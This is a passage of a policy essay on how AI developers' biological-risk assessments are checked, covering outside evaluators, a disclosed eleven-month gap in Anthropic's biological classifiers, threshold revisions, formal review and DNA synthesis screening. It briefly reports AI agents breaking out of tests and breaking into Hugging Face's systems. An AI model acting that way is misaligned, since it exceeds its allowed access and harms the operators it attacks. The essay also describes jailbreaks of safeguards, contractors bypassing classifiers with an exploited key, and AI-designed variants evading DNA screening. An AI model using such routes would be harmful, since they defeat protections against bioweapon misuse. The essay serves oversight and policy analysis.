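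Peppin, Reuel and colleagues made the most thorough sceptical argument in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024). They argued that governments should not rely on or require assessments that lack a sound theory of how harm would happen or a rigorous way to test it. Several of them worked for the AI companies Cohere and Mistral, which had an interest in avoiding burdensome rules, but others came from universities and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body.

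They examined two ways AI might increase biological risk. The first was that chatbots could give people information that helps them plan an attack. In an early study, three small groups of students tried to get such information from chatbots. The study concluded that chatbots could make dangerous agents widely accessible, but it had no comparison group using only the internet, so it could not show that the chatbots made any difference.

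Later studies did make that comparison. A RAND study of 45 participants found that people with a chatbot did not produce significantly better attack plans, and an OpenAI study of 100 found no statistically significant benefit. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but gave too little detail for outsiders to judge the result. Peppin and colleagues added that planning is only an early stage of an attack, and that they knew of no study linking better information to success at the later stages.

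The second possibility was that specialised tools could help someone design a more dangerous agent. Peppin and colleagues reasoned that if a tool often failed at the purpose it was built for, its value to an attacker was also limited for now. AlphaFold's predictions, for example, were less useful for designing drugs than structures determined by experiment.

Peppin and colleagues' concern about mandates is worth taking seriously, because a bad compulsory test could make developers spend time on the wrong danger or let them claim that a risky model was safe because it had passed. They wanted researchers to study the whole chain of events leading to an attack and to pay more attention to models built for biology. They did not claim that AI could never increase the risk.

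A study can miss a real effect because it is too small. The early studies were weak evidence either way on whether chatbots helped attackers. Peppin and colleagues acknowledged the small samples but concluded that the models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk.

Newer evidence on information counts against them. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with mid-2025 models were far more accurate on difficult biology problems than novices with only the internet. A RAND study by Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey in December 2025 found that current models could guide users through technical processes needed to develop biological weapons. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* cites the RAND study as a reason to think the danger may be greater than earlier work suggested.

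The evidence on practical work is more mixed. The 2025 laboratory trial covered some of the later stages that earlier studies had left out, and found no significant benefit for novices. This fits the sceptics' view that information is not enough. However, the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect, and the models it tested are now old. The working bacteriophages made from Evo's designs show that specialised models can do far more than their early critics might have expected, though bacteriophages do not infect people.

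Peppin and colleagues' criticism of the methods has held up better than their reassurance about the models. More than a year and a half later, Anterola and colleagues still could not find enough evidence for a numerical threshold in biology, and Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on how to model the risk. Since 2024, researchers have learned a lot about what AI can do, but less about how that changes the chance of an attack.

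This is a strong argument against a law that bans any model above a precise level of estimated risk, but a weaker one against requiring developers to assess their models at all. A law could require them to run suitable tests, report their methods in full, state their assumptions and have someone else examine their reasoning, none of which depends on knowing the probability of an attack. Laboratories have to assess their risks even though nobody can calculate the chance of most accidents, and formal review of dangerous research began long before anyone could measure how well it worked.

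A requirement could also help produce the missing evidence. Developers control access to usage records and to versions of their models without safeguards. If they decide what to share, outside researchers may never get the data they need to improve the methods. But any compulsory test would need regular revision, because a question set that was informative in 2024 may provide very little information about a model released in 2026.

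### Does a standard method exist?

For laboratory work, ISO 35001 and the WHO manual provide a common sequence of steps for assessing risk, and funders and universities have further tools for judging the potential for misuse. These methods standardise the procedure, but reviewers can still disagree about the probability of harm or the benefits of the work. They do know who will do the work, where and with what precautions.

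For general-purpose models, outsiders can use the STREAM reporting standard to check whether a developer has explained its tests properly. There are several competing ways to estimate the risk, but no accepted method for turning test results into a probability of harm or a decision about release.

Biological AI models do not yet have a common reporting standard or an accepted method for judging their risk. Developers can choose from several scoring systems and lists of dangerous capabilities, but often have to adapt them to their own type of model. A reviewer can still reject a clearly reckless release plan, such as publishing a model that reliably designs dangerous viruses, but in less obvious cases two competent reviewers could reasonably disagree.

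## What have outsiders found when they checked developers' assessments?

Few outsiders have examined a developer's judgement about biological risk, and most of the published checks concern Anthropic. The reviewers broadly accepted the company's conclusions about its biological thresholds but criticised its evidence. The worst failure on record is an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological filters, which became public because Anthropic disclosed it.

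### Who checks, and on what terms?

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Their first joint test, in 2024, was of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model did worse than human experts on biology research questions, but sometimes beat them when it could use bioinformatics tools. The testers also used jailbreaks to get answers that the safeguards should have blocked.

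Taxpayers fund both bodies, so neither needs developers' money, although both need their cooperation. By contrast, Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab is meant to speed up medical research and ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. If the companies pay the full amount, two-thirds of the lab's money will come from developers whose models could pose that risk.

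The nonprofit SecureBio does most of the published outside testing in biology. In its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*, SecureBio says it asks for versions of a model without safety filters and keeps control of the analysis. It sometimes charges a company for the cost of an assessment, but discloses this and never accepts payment that depends on the result. Developers see its reports in advance and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but not unfavourable findings.

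These are SecureBio's own rules, and a developer can offer less than they call for. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's three tiers of outside evaluator. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after its current review.

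SecureBio has also helped to create some of the tests used in the work it reviews. An online profile, *SecureBio*, lists several that Anthropic used to assess Claude Mythos Preview. Few organisations know enough about both virology and AI to write such tests, so the same people may end up writing them and checking how a developer interprets the results.

METR, a nonprofit that mainly studies whether AI systems could act dangerously on their own, is the only evaluator in the highest tier. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly say whether it thinks the redactions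 were justified. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators cannot own its shares or depend on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

The METR team can publish on Anthropic's risks and incidents in general, but it does not specialise in biology. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend.

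OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their work concerns how models behave and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect bad behaviour, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. None of the announced projects covers biological risk.

| Arrangement | What can the assessor see? | Does it cover biology? | Who controls publication? |
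|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's reviews for Anthropic | The unredacted chapter on chemical and biological risk | Yes | Anthropic must approve |
| METR at Anthropic | Most of what an internal risk assessor can see | Not its main subject | METR, subject to narrow redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and approved staff | No | Apollo, but OpenAI can have confidential information removed |
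| METR at OpenAI | Records and versions of the model from one large training run | No | METR, on similar terms |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and OpenAI's tests of their behaviour | No | Transluce, but not for results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | No | Goodfire, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication, according to its November announcement. The restrictions on interviews may matter more. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI chooses which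 employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names.

OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

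At both companies, the assessors with the deepest access are studying how models behave. One reason is that several AI agents broke out of their tests or attacked real systems during 2026. But biological misuse is one of the main dangers in both companies' safety frameworks, and the organisation best placed to check it has the weakest publication rights of any evaluator working with Anthropic.

### Reading the unredacted report

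SecureBio's first review for Anthropic, which Anthropic treated as a pilot, covered the chemical and biological part of the February 2026 risk report. Homeland Security News Wire's *OUR PICKS* lists the review under the name of SecureBio's Andrew Liu and includes SecureBio's description of it as "the first of its kind".

In its February report, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet give uplift to well-resourced groups trying to make novel weapons, or give novices enough help to make them. The public version left out some of the supporting detail. A reviewer with the full text can check whether the missing passages support the conclusion and whether Anthropic had good reason to remove them.

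METR (2026) reviewed a different chapter of the same report, on the risk that AI could automate research and development. It found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion and had miscounted a survey response. METR then published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match. A reviewer can therefore find errors that the company's own staff missed just by reading a document and asking questions.

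But the reviewer starts from what the company has written. In February, Anthropic had not thought to examine the platforms its contractors used, so its report did not treat them as a source of risk.

### The missing filters

Anthropic disclosed the problem in its next risk report, in August. It had introduced the biological classifiers in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web notes that the vast majority of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models rather than just rate a fixed set of answers.

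The cause was a software setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off both the blocking and the logging, so a dangerous request left no trace in any review system. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers covered by CB-1, its lower threshold. It added that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors before April 2026.

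Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message sent through the platforms in those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and another 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations, and found a handful that were potentially dual-use but no clearly concerning misuse.

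This is reassuring, though not conclusive. A model made the first selection, and it could have missed requests that looked like ordinary research. A bigger weakness is that staff read fewer than one in ten of the red-teaming conversations. Anthropic itself said that a red-teaming job would have given an attacker the access they needed. Such a job would also have given them a good excuse for asking dangerous questions.

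Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It still raised its rating of the chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low but not negligible", according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*. It also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that it had missed similar problems.

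The August report described a second failure involving contractors. A few of them had exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic learned about the access from an outside tip and cut it off within 90 minutes.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing all this, including a correction to its own earlier rating. The Next Web pointed out that no rival had published anything comparable about its safeguards. Outsiders cannot tell whether the others have no such gaps, have not looked for them, or have found them and not disclosed them.

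### A threshold that moved

The August report also explained a change to CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. A model previously reached it if it could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, but must now be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise.

The timing of Anthropic's threshold revision invites suspicion. In February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not uplift well-resourced groups. It revised the threshold in May. In June it released Mythos 5, which it said could significantly uplift such groups if it had no safeguards, but it placed the model below the new threshold. The old threshold's wording, "significantly help", means much the same as "significantly uplift", so Mythos 5 might well have crossed the old threshold.

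There is a case for the new wording. Anthropic regards a shortage of rare specialists as the main barrier to novel weapons, so it makes sense to ask whether a model can replace them. Almost any good research assistant "significantly helps" a team of biologists, and a threshold that every new model crosses would do little to help the company identify which models need extra protection. Anthropic also disclosed the change openly, listing it among the changes to its policy near the front of the August report.

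The practical effect may have been small as well, because Anthropic restricted biology requests to the public version of Mythos 5 anyway.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety measures before it reached the third. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, it had not fully done so when it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025. The company replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that it had defined capability thresholds for the fourth level. But those thresholds lacked the detailed warning signs it had originally promised.

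Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that because Anthropic can change the contents of its 2026 policy at any time, the policy is a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, and everyone else has to rely on trust.

Both sides could be right about CB-2. The new definition may be better, and Anthropic may also have been more willing to adopt it because a valuable model was about to cross the old threshold. An outsider can compare the two wordings but cannot see how much each reason influenced the company. If someone else had controlled the definition, Anthropic would have had to persuade them to change it before the release.

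### Checking Mythos 5.1 from public evidence

In September 2026, outside reviewers examined Anthropic's decision that Claude Mythos 5.1 also fell below CB-2. Using only the published evidence, they agreed that the model was unlikely to have reached the threshold, but they were much less satisfied with how Anthropic had made the decision.

The decision relied heavily on exercises in which experts judged the model's ideas and advice. The reviewers thought that fewer than ten experts might have taken part, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. One or two unusually strict or generous experts could have changed the overall findings. The reviewers wanted Anthropic to recruit more experts and develop new automated tests, since they knew of none for CB-2 it had introduced after 28 May.

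They also suspected that one automated test, in which people and models worked on a problem about designing RNA sequences, had underestimated the model. The people could spend two to three hours on the problem. The model had two hours of computer use and up to one million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Those tokens would have cost an ordinary customer about $50, while the reviewers put a suitable scientist's pay at $150 to $250 an hour. They estimated that the people had received two to ten times as many resources as the model.

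Price is a crude way to compare a scientist's work with a computer's, so the estimate does not show that the score was too low. But Anthropic could easily check by raising the model's limit and seeing whether it did better. The reviewers asked the company either to do this or to justify the limit.

The reviewers' most serious complaint was the lack of outside checking. Anthropic had given other organisations a nearly finished version of the model to test for other dangers, such as acting autonomously, but it disclosed no independent assessment of chemical or biological risk. The reviewers treated SecureBio's work on the February report as a minimum standard. An assessor should see all the private data behind the decision, be able to ask follow-up questions and publish its conclusions.

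Their agreement with Anthropic is therefore weaker support than it sounds. They confirmed that Anthropic's conclusion followed from what it had published, but could not check whether that material was complete or representative.

Outside organisations tested the next version, Mythos 5.2, before its release, although Anthropic again made the CB-2 decision itself. In October SecureBio was reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August report. That report covers the period up to 15 July, so the review concerns Mythos 5 and earlier models, and Anthropic has since replaced Mythos 5 twice. The report also disclosed an unreleased model, somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, that had not undergone all the tests Anthropic runs before a release.

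### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

OpenAI has a better record than Anthropic on outside biology tests before release. SecureBio published reports on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, though they cover only what the models can do. No outsider has published a review, like the one SecureBio carried out for Anthropic, of OpenAI's full argument that the remaining biological risk is acceptable.

Outside assessors have also had to accept limits on what they could say about OpenAI. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, mainly on software tasks, and opened its report with a warning that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text. There is no evidence that they removed anything unfavourable, but a reader cannot give the report as much weight as one that OpenAI had no power to block.

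Assessors also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They had been closely involved with a METR report about OpenAI's AI agents breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust" and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and argued that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI denies dismissing them for raising safety concerns.

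Whichever account is right, other employees may now hesitate to volunteer information to an assessor. This could affect biology assessments too, because an engineer who notices that a filter is not running may mention it to a colleague long before it appears in any document.

Less evidence is available for Google DeepMind and xAI, because neither has published an outside review like SecureBio's. Both have also released models before publishing the safety documents. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a model card in August. The companies may have finished their biology tests before release, but nobody outside could have checked the results before the public had the models.

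Epoch AI compared the biological tests used by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The three most common tests, which included SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, were publicly described. For many of the others, the companies had published too little detail for outsiders to interpret the results.

Outsiders have paid even less attention to developers of biological AI models. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that a White House framework from August 2026 excludes open-weight models from federal security review. If so, the genome models that anyone can download and modify would not get even a voluntary government check under that framework.

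### What would an outsider have caught?

The filter gap was an engineering mistake, and nothing suggests that Anthropic left the filters off to save money or please its contractors. It also had little to do with the immature science of risk assessment. Anyone could have found it by logging in as a contractor and checking whether a harmless request designed to trigger the classifier got through. An assessor who only read the February chapter had no reason to try this, but one with access to the company's systems could have listed every route to the models and tested each.

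METR's team might have found the problem if it had arrived a year earlier, but people who study misaligned models would not necessarily think to check the biological filters on a contractor platform. A biosecurity assessor would be more likely to think of it, but SecureBio does not have that level of access.

An experiment in the August report suggests how useful internal access can be to a reviewer. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to company documents, code and Slack channels, and had it review the section on misalignment. In 24 minutes the model produced three criticisms that Anthropic accepted as fair, including that one passage was more reassuring than the full record justified. The model could compare the report with what employees had been telling one another, which most human outsiders cannot do. But a company's own model is not an independent reviewer, and Mythos 5 did not examine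 the biology chapter.

Companies' incentives explain the restrictions on assessors and the late safety documents better than the need to protect sensitive information does. A communications team doesn't need to approve an assessor's findings to protect legitimate company secrets or keep dangerous biological details from being published. According to the Reuters report carried by CNA, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. The Belfer Center at Harvard describes company safety frameworks as useful but vulnerable to competitive pressure. Outsiders can easily spot these problems but have so far had little power to fix them.

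The threshold change probably involved both incentives and science. Anthropic had a commercial reason to avoid crossing the old threshold, but there is no agreed way to define when help with a novel weapon becomes unacceptable. An independent assessor could have objected in May, before the release of Mythos 5, and forced the company to answer in public, though it could not have proved that the old definition was correct.

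The best explanation for the uncertainty about whether Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-2 is that the science is immature. No test yet shows whether a model can replace one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. More experts and a larger computing allowance would have strengthened the evidence, and outsiders noticed both weaknesses without special access. But a fully independent panel with all of Anthropic's data would also have lacked such a test, and might have reached the same answer with no more confidence.

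## Which features of formal review carry over to AI models?

Since even a fully independent panel would have had no reliable test for CB-2, it is fair to ask what formal review would add. Bloomfield and colleagues gave the best-known answer in 2024. Their argument has four premises:

1. Where research could gravely harm other people, society requires formal review and does not rely on scientists' voluntary agreements alone.
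2. Academic developers are under pressure to publish quickly.
3. Developers lack expertise in biosecurity.
4. There is no standard way to assess the risk.

They concluded that voluntary assessment is necessary but insufficient, and that governments should require independent evaluation of the most advanced biological models before release. They did not expect the models of 2024 to pose a substantial risk, but they wanted a system in place before later models did.

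The argument also has the unstated premise that outside reviewers would assess risk better than developers. It is mainly about biological models, many of them developed in academia, so it may not apply equally well to a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Do the premises hold?

Precedents exist, but they are narrower than the first premise suggests. IRBs protect the people in a study, not third parties, and most dual-use rules apply only to institutions that take federal money. Dual-use review is the closest precedent for academic developers because it considers what other people might do with the results. Drug regulation is a closer precedent for a company that sells a model to millions of people. Palmer, Potter and colleagues point out in *Biosecure-LLM Framework* that drug companies may not approve their own drugs and banks may not audit their own reserves.

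Current practice supports review of physical work more clearly than review of software. In July 2026, the US government considered computational research and left nearly all of it outside its prohibition. But if the reason for review is that research could harm other people, the same reason applies to a model that could contribute to that harm.

The premise about pressure holds for both academics and companies, though the pressure differs. An academic wants to publish before a rival does and gets little credit for weeks spent on a risk assessment, while a company wants revenue. Palmer and colleagues argue that a company's conflict of interest is structural, because safeguards use computing power, slow the model down and may block things that customers would pay for. Companies don't always yield to this pressure. Anthropic, for example, kept wider biology restrictions on Mythos 5.1 than its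 own thresholds required. The premise gives outsiders a reason to check a developer's assessment, but it doesn't show that any particular assessment is wrong.

A careful developer might want review to be compulsory, because a rule that applies to every developer removes much of the competitive disadvantage of being careful. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain et al., 2026) describes how voluntary restraint puts careful institutions at a disadvantage against less careful competitors. The paper is about military uses of AI, but the same thing could happen with biological safeguards.

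The argument that developers lack expertise is weak for frontier companies. Anthropic, for example, employs biology specialists, hires outside testers and can see how people use its models, which few regulators could match. Independence is still a problem, because those specialists work for the company that wants to release the model.

Most academic developers lack this expertise, although they can bring it in. Three of Bloomfield's co-authors had also worked on the paper that introduced Evo. Evo's developers had considered misuse when they chose the training data, but they could not control what others did with the published weights.

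The premise about methods applies to review boards as well as developers, which is a problem for the argument. A board would have the same question sets and the same few trials, and would be no better at turning a score into a probability of attack. If the lack of a method makes a developer's judgement unreliable, it makes the board's unreliable too, and the board could impose its mistakes on everyone.

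The best reply is that review can help create the method. Congress made IRBs compulsory five years before the Belmont Report set out the principles behind them. A panel ruling on a genome model would have to decide which tests to accept and how much risk was too much. If it published its reasons, the next developer could prepare the same kind of evidence, and critics could challenge them. A panel would also see models from competing companies, so it could notice if two companies had set different thresholds for the same danger.

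Precedents work only if the panel explains its decisions in public, which the US health department's dual-use reviewers did not do. Precedents would make decisions more consistent and easier to challenge, but they would not guarantee that the panel was right.

Centralised assessments of what models can do would also help small developers, because a university group could use a shared test instead of inventing its own. Lu and Lewis argue in *Governance strategies for biological AI* that such assessments would speed up development, and that leaving all the testing to developers can burden innovation.

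The argument for formal review is strong for academic developers because they usually lack the expertise, tests and time to assess risk themselves. For frontier companies, the argument has to rest mainly on their conflict of interest. That conflict is enough to justify independent scrutiny, but a regulator could not assume that it knew more than the company.

### How a model differs from an experiment

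A biosafety committee reviews a research plan before work starts. AI developers learn much of what a model can do only after training it, so a committee that reviewed only the training plan would miss many of the model's capabilities.

Reviewers could examine a model before training and again before release. At the first review, they can know what data and how much computing power the developer will use. Bloomfield and colleagues would start with models trained on very large amounts of biological data using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and with smaller models trained on especially sensitive data that few people can get. At the second review, reviewers would test the finished model. Drug regulation similarly has one check before human trials and another before sale.

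Training data may be a better trigger for review than computing power. Hindustan Times notes that a relatively lightweight model can design new bacteriophages after further training on detailed biological data. A review just before release would come too late if someone had already stolen the weights or an employee had misused the model.

Regulators can halt a laboratory's research, as the CDC did when it suspended Texas A&M's work with select agents, but nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. This makes review before release more important, because a mistaken approval, unlike a mistaken refusal, can't be reversed. It also makes review harder, because reviewers have to consider what other people could turn the model into. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that retraining a published model often costs much less than training a large new one.

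The reviewers therefore need the power to stop a release, not just to comment on it. Sahoo and colleagues warn of "laundering", in which an institution treats documenting its deliberations as dealing with the problem. A panel that published its objections after the weights were online would be open to the same criticism. If a company runs the model as a service, a regulator could still order changes or a suspension after release.

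Local committees are a poor model for AI companies, because a committee of Anthropic employees would be judging their colleagues' work, as university committees often do. But formal review doesn't have to be local. The July 2026 policy on pathogen research puts federal review above the institution's own, as Mondaq explains. Rules for AI could copy only the federal review.

Moving review out of the company would not remove every conflict of interest. Palmer and colleagues warn of regulatory capture, in which companies come to control the regulator that is supposed to control them. They expect AI companies to have far more money, technical skill and political access than any new regulator. This risk is a reason to give the regulator secure funding and publish its decisions. It hardly justifies leaving review with the companies, since they would then control the decisions directly.

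Few people know enough about both AI and dangerous pathogens to review a model, and developers want to hire them too. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, who was lead author on the 2026 study of how much models help novices with biology, has worked at OpenAI since June, according to Hindustan Times. If every university had to set up its own expert committee, there would be far too few of these people to staff the committees.

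One national panel would need far fewer experts, and no member would have to know everything. A virologist could judge whether a capability was dangerous, while a machine-learning specialist checked whether the testers had got the best performance from the model. Lu and Lewis recommend government-funded training that combines the two fields, but it will take years to produce experienced reviewers.

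Palmer and colleagues add that financial regulators cannot reproduce every complex trade, yet nobody concludes that trading firms should regulate themselves. The comparison answers the claim that AI is too complicated for outsiders to oversee. It is less helpful on the shortage of assessment methods, because financial auditors can use established accounting standards, while biosecurity reviewers have nothing comparable for AI models.

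### What would delay cost?

Review takes time, and the delay may harm people other than the developer. Lu and Lewis argue that the usual focus on misuse can hide the benefits of biological AI, such as new antibiotics and treatments for very rare diseases. They also note that many useful tasks are hard to distinguish from malicious ones, so a cautious reviewer could block good research without making anyone safer.

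How much a review's delay matters depends on the model. A 90-day review, the target for the new federal panel on pathogen research, would be short compared with the years it takes to develop a drug, but for a frontier company it could be as long as the gap between two model releases. A regulator could reduce the delay by reviewing the company's safeguards once and then checking only what had changed, but it would have to notice when a supposedly minor update had added an important capability.

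Bloomfield and colleagues propose keeping the scope of review narrow. Most biological models would need no review, automated tests would speed up review of the rest, and officials would begin with a presumption in favour of openness. This would protect most academic work, provided that officials did not expand the list of models that need review each year.

Competition between countries is a harder problem. If American developers had to wait and Chinese developers did not, scientists could download a Chinese model. In 2024 Bloomfield and colleagues found that 58% of the publications describing leading biological models had an American author, as did those describing 18 of the 20 models trained with the most computing power. An American rule would have covered most of the leading models at that time, but those figures are now more than two years old. Bloomfield and colleagues wanted countries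 to harmonise their rules, but thought that the countries with the most advanced AI should put effective evaluation ahead of uniformity.

The case for delaying an American model is weaker when a similar foreign model has been released without review, because the delay would prevent little harm. That reasoning does not apply to a model that would give users a dangerous ability they could not get elsewhere, so reviewers would need to compare each new model with what people can already download.

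### Could control sit at the DNA order instead?

The main rival proposal is to control the step from a digital design to physical material, rather than the models themselves. Most biologists who want to build a designed protein or virus order the DNA from a supplier. A supplier that screens orders compares the DNA with known dangerous sequences, checks the customer and can refuse the order.

In the 2024 *Science* editorial *Protein design meets biosecurity*, David Baker, who directs a protein-design institute at the University of Washington, and George Church, a Harvard geneticist, feared that overly restrictive AI rules would hold back research on medicines and environmental problems. They proposed that DNA suppliers and DNA-making machines screen every sequence and keep a record of it, with encryption to protect trade secrets. Investigators could search the records only in exceptional circumstances,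 under criteria set in advance.

The records matter because screening might fail, as Baker and Church accepted. An AI tool can design a protein that looks little like any natural one, so a comparison with known sequences may miss it. Baker and Church argued that an attacker would be very unlikely to succeed at the first attempt, so investigators could use the records to trace an emerging threat to its source. Knowing that records were being kept might also deter people.

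The big advantage of screening over model review is that it works the same way whichever model produced the design. It can catch an order based on a Chinese model, a stolen one or no model at all. It also puts little burden on AI developers, because most of the work falls to DNA suppliers, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* points out. This may help explain its popularity. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* lists Baker among the signatories of the June 2026 letter calling for compulsory screening, alongside the heads of the leading AI companies. Leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA also signed, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

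The worry about unfamiliar designs was justified. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested screening software on AI-designed variants of hazardous proteins. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that they generated more than 75,000 variants and that the software did not catch them consistently. The researchers helped produce a fix, which still missed a small fraction. A variant that passes the screen may not work as a protein, so the study measured how well the software detects variants, not the chance of an attack. The quick repair also shows an advantage of screening, since nobody can patch a published model on other people's computers.

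Bloomfield and colleagues support compulsory screening but think it insufficient. Scientists have known for decades how to make short pieces of DNA themselves, so some people could avoid the supplier. Records help investigators mainly after something has gone wrong. Ordering DNA is also only one step, and if a chatbot helps someone grow a natural pathogen, there may be no suspicious order to stop.

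Commercial pressure affects DNA suppliers as well as AI developers. A supplier that screens carefully has costs that a careless competitor avoids. The Scientist's *It's not safe to leave biosecurity to the honor system* argues that screening must therefore become compulsory as well as technically better. Bloomfield and colleagues make the same argument about AI models.

### The American screening rules of November 2026

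On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new national policy that partly answers these objections. According to NTI, anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the benchtop machines that make them from certified suppliers. The suppliers must:

- send every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, through approved screening software;
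- verify their customers;
- report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

New benchtop machines must refuse any job that approved software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

Suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids previously vouched for themselves. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, NIST, the federal standards institute, will now set the standards, verify the screening software, and test suppliers with simulated attempts to evade their screening. The health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

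When the rules take full effect in October 2027, screening for federally funded buyers will be mandatory and follow common criteria, with outside checks and penalties. No American rule combines all four features for the release of an AI model. The new records also provide part of the audit trail that Baker and Church wanted, though they proposed logging every sequence.

The largest gap is still private buyers, since a terrorist could buy without federal funding. NTI notes that suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may choose to screen everyone, but that nothing requires them to. It wants Congress to combine two pending bills to close the gap.

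Biosecurity specialists welcomed the new US rules on synthetic DNA but were cautious. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of *Science*'s reporting, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University as calling the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, though he doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worried that a buyer could split an order to stay below the length limit. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy leaves older benchtop machines in use, and that scientists can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch.

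Screening also lacks a complete method. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that, under the previous framework, suppliers were due to start screening sequences on 13 October by what they do as well as what they resemble. Less than two weeks before that date, the government had not issued the guidance it had promised. NIST now has to develop standards for a similar task. The government has therefore decided that an incomplete method is enough to justify compulsory screening, which makes it harder to argue that formal review of AI models must wait for a perfect one.

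Foreign suppliers are another gap. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign companies might adopt American standards to keep American customers. That could spread screening without a treaty, but suppliers that don't sell to the United States wouldn't have this incentive.

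Even supporters of screening do not expect it to catch everything. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) aim for more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want 90% of providers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. Meeting both targets would make an attack much harder, but an attacker could still find some suppliers with inadequate screening. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* calls compulsory screening the most important step but only one part of the defences needed.

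The November policy strengthens Baker and Church's case most for biological AI models that are already public, because no reviewer can take them back. It also sometimes allows a reviewer to approve a release that would have been too risky without screening. It does much less to address a general-purpose model that helps with several stages of an attack, or a new model that is unusually good at designing sequences that screeners miss. Someone has to test new models for this ability before release, and screeners could also use the results to learn what to fix.

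### Feature by feature

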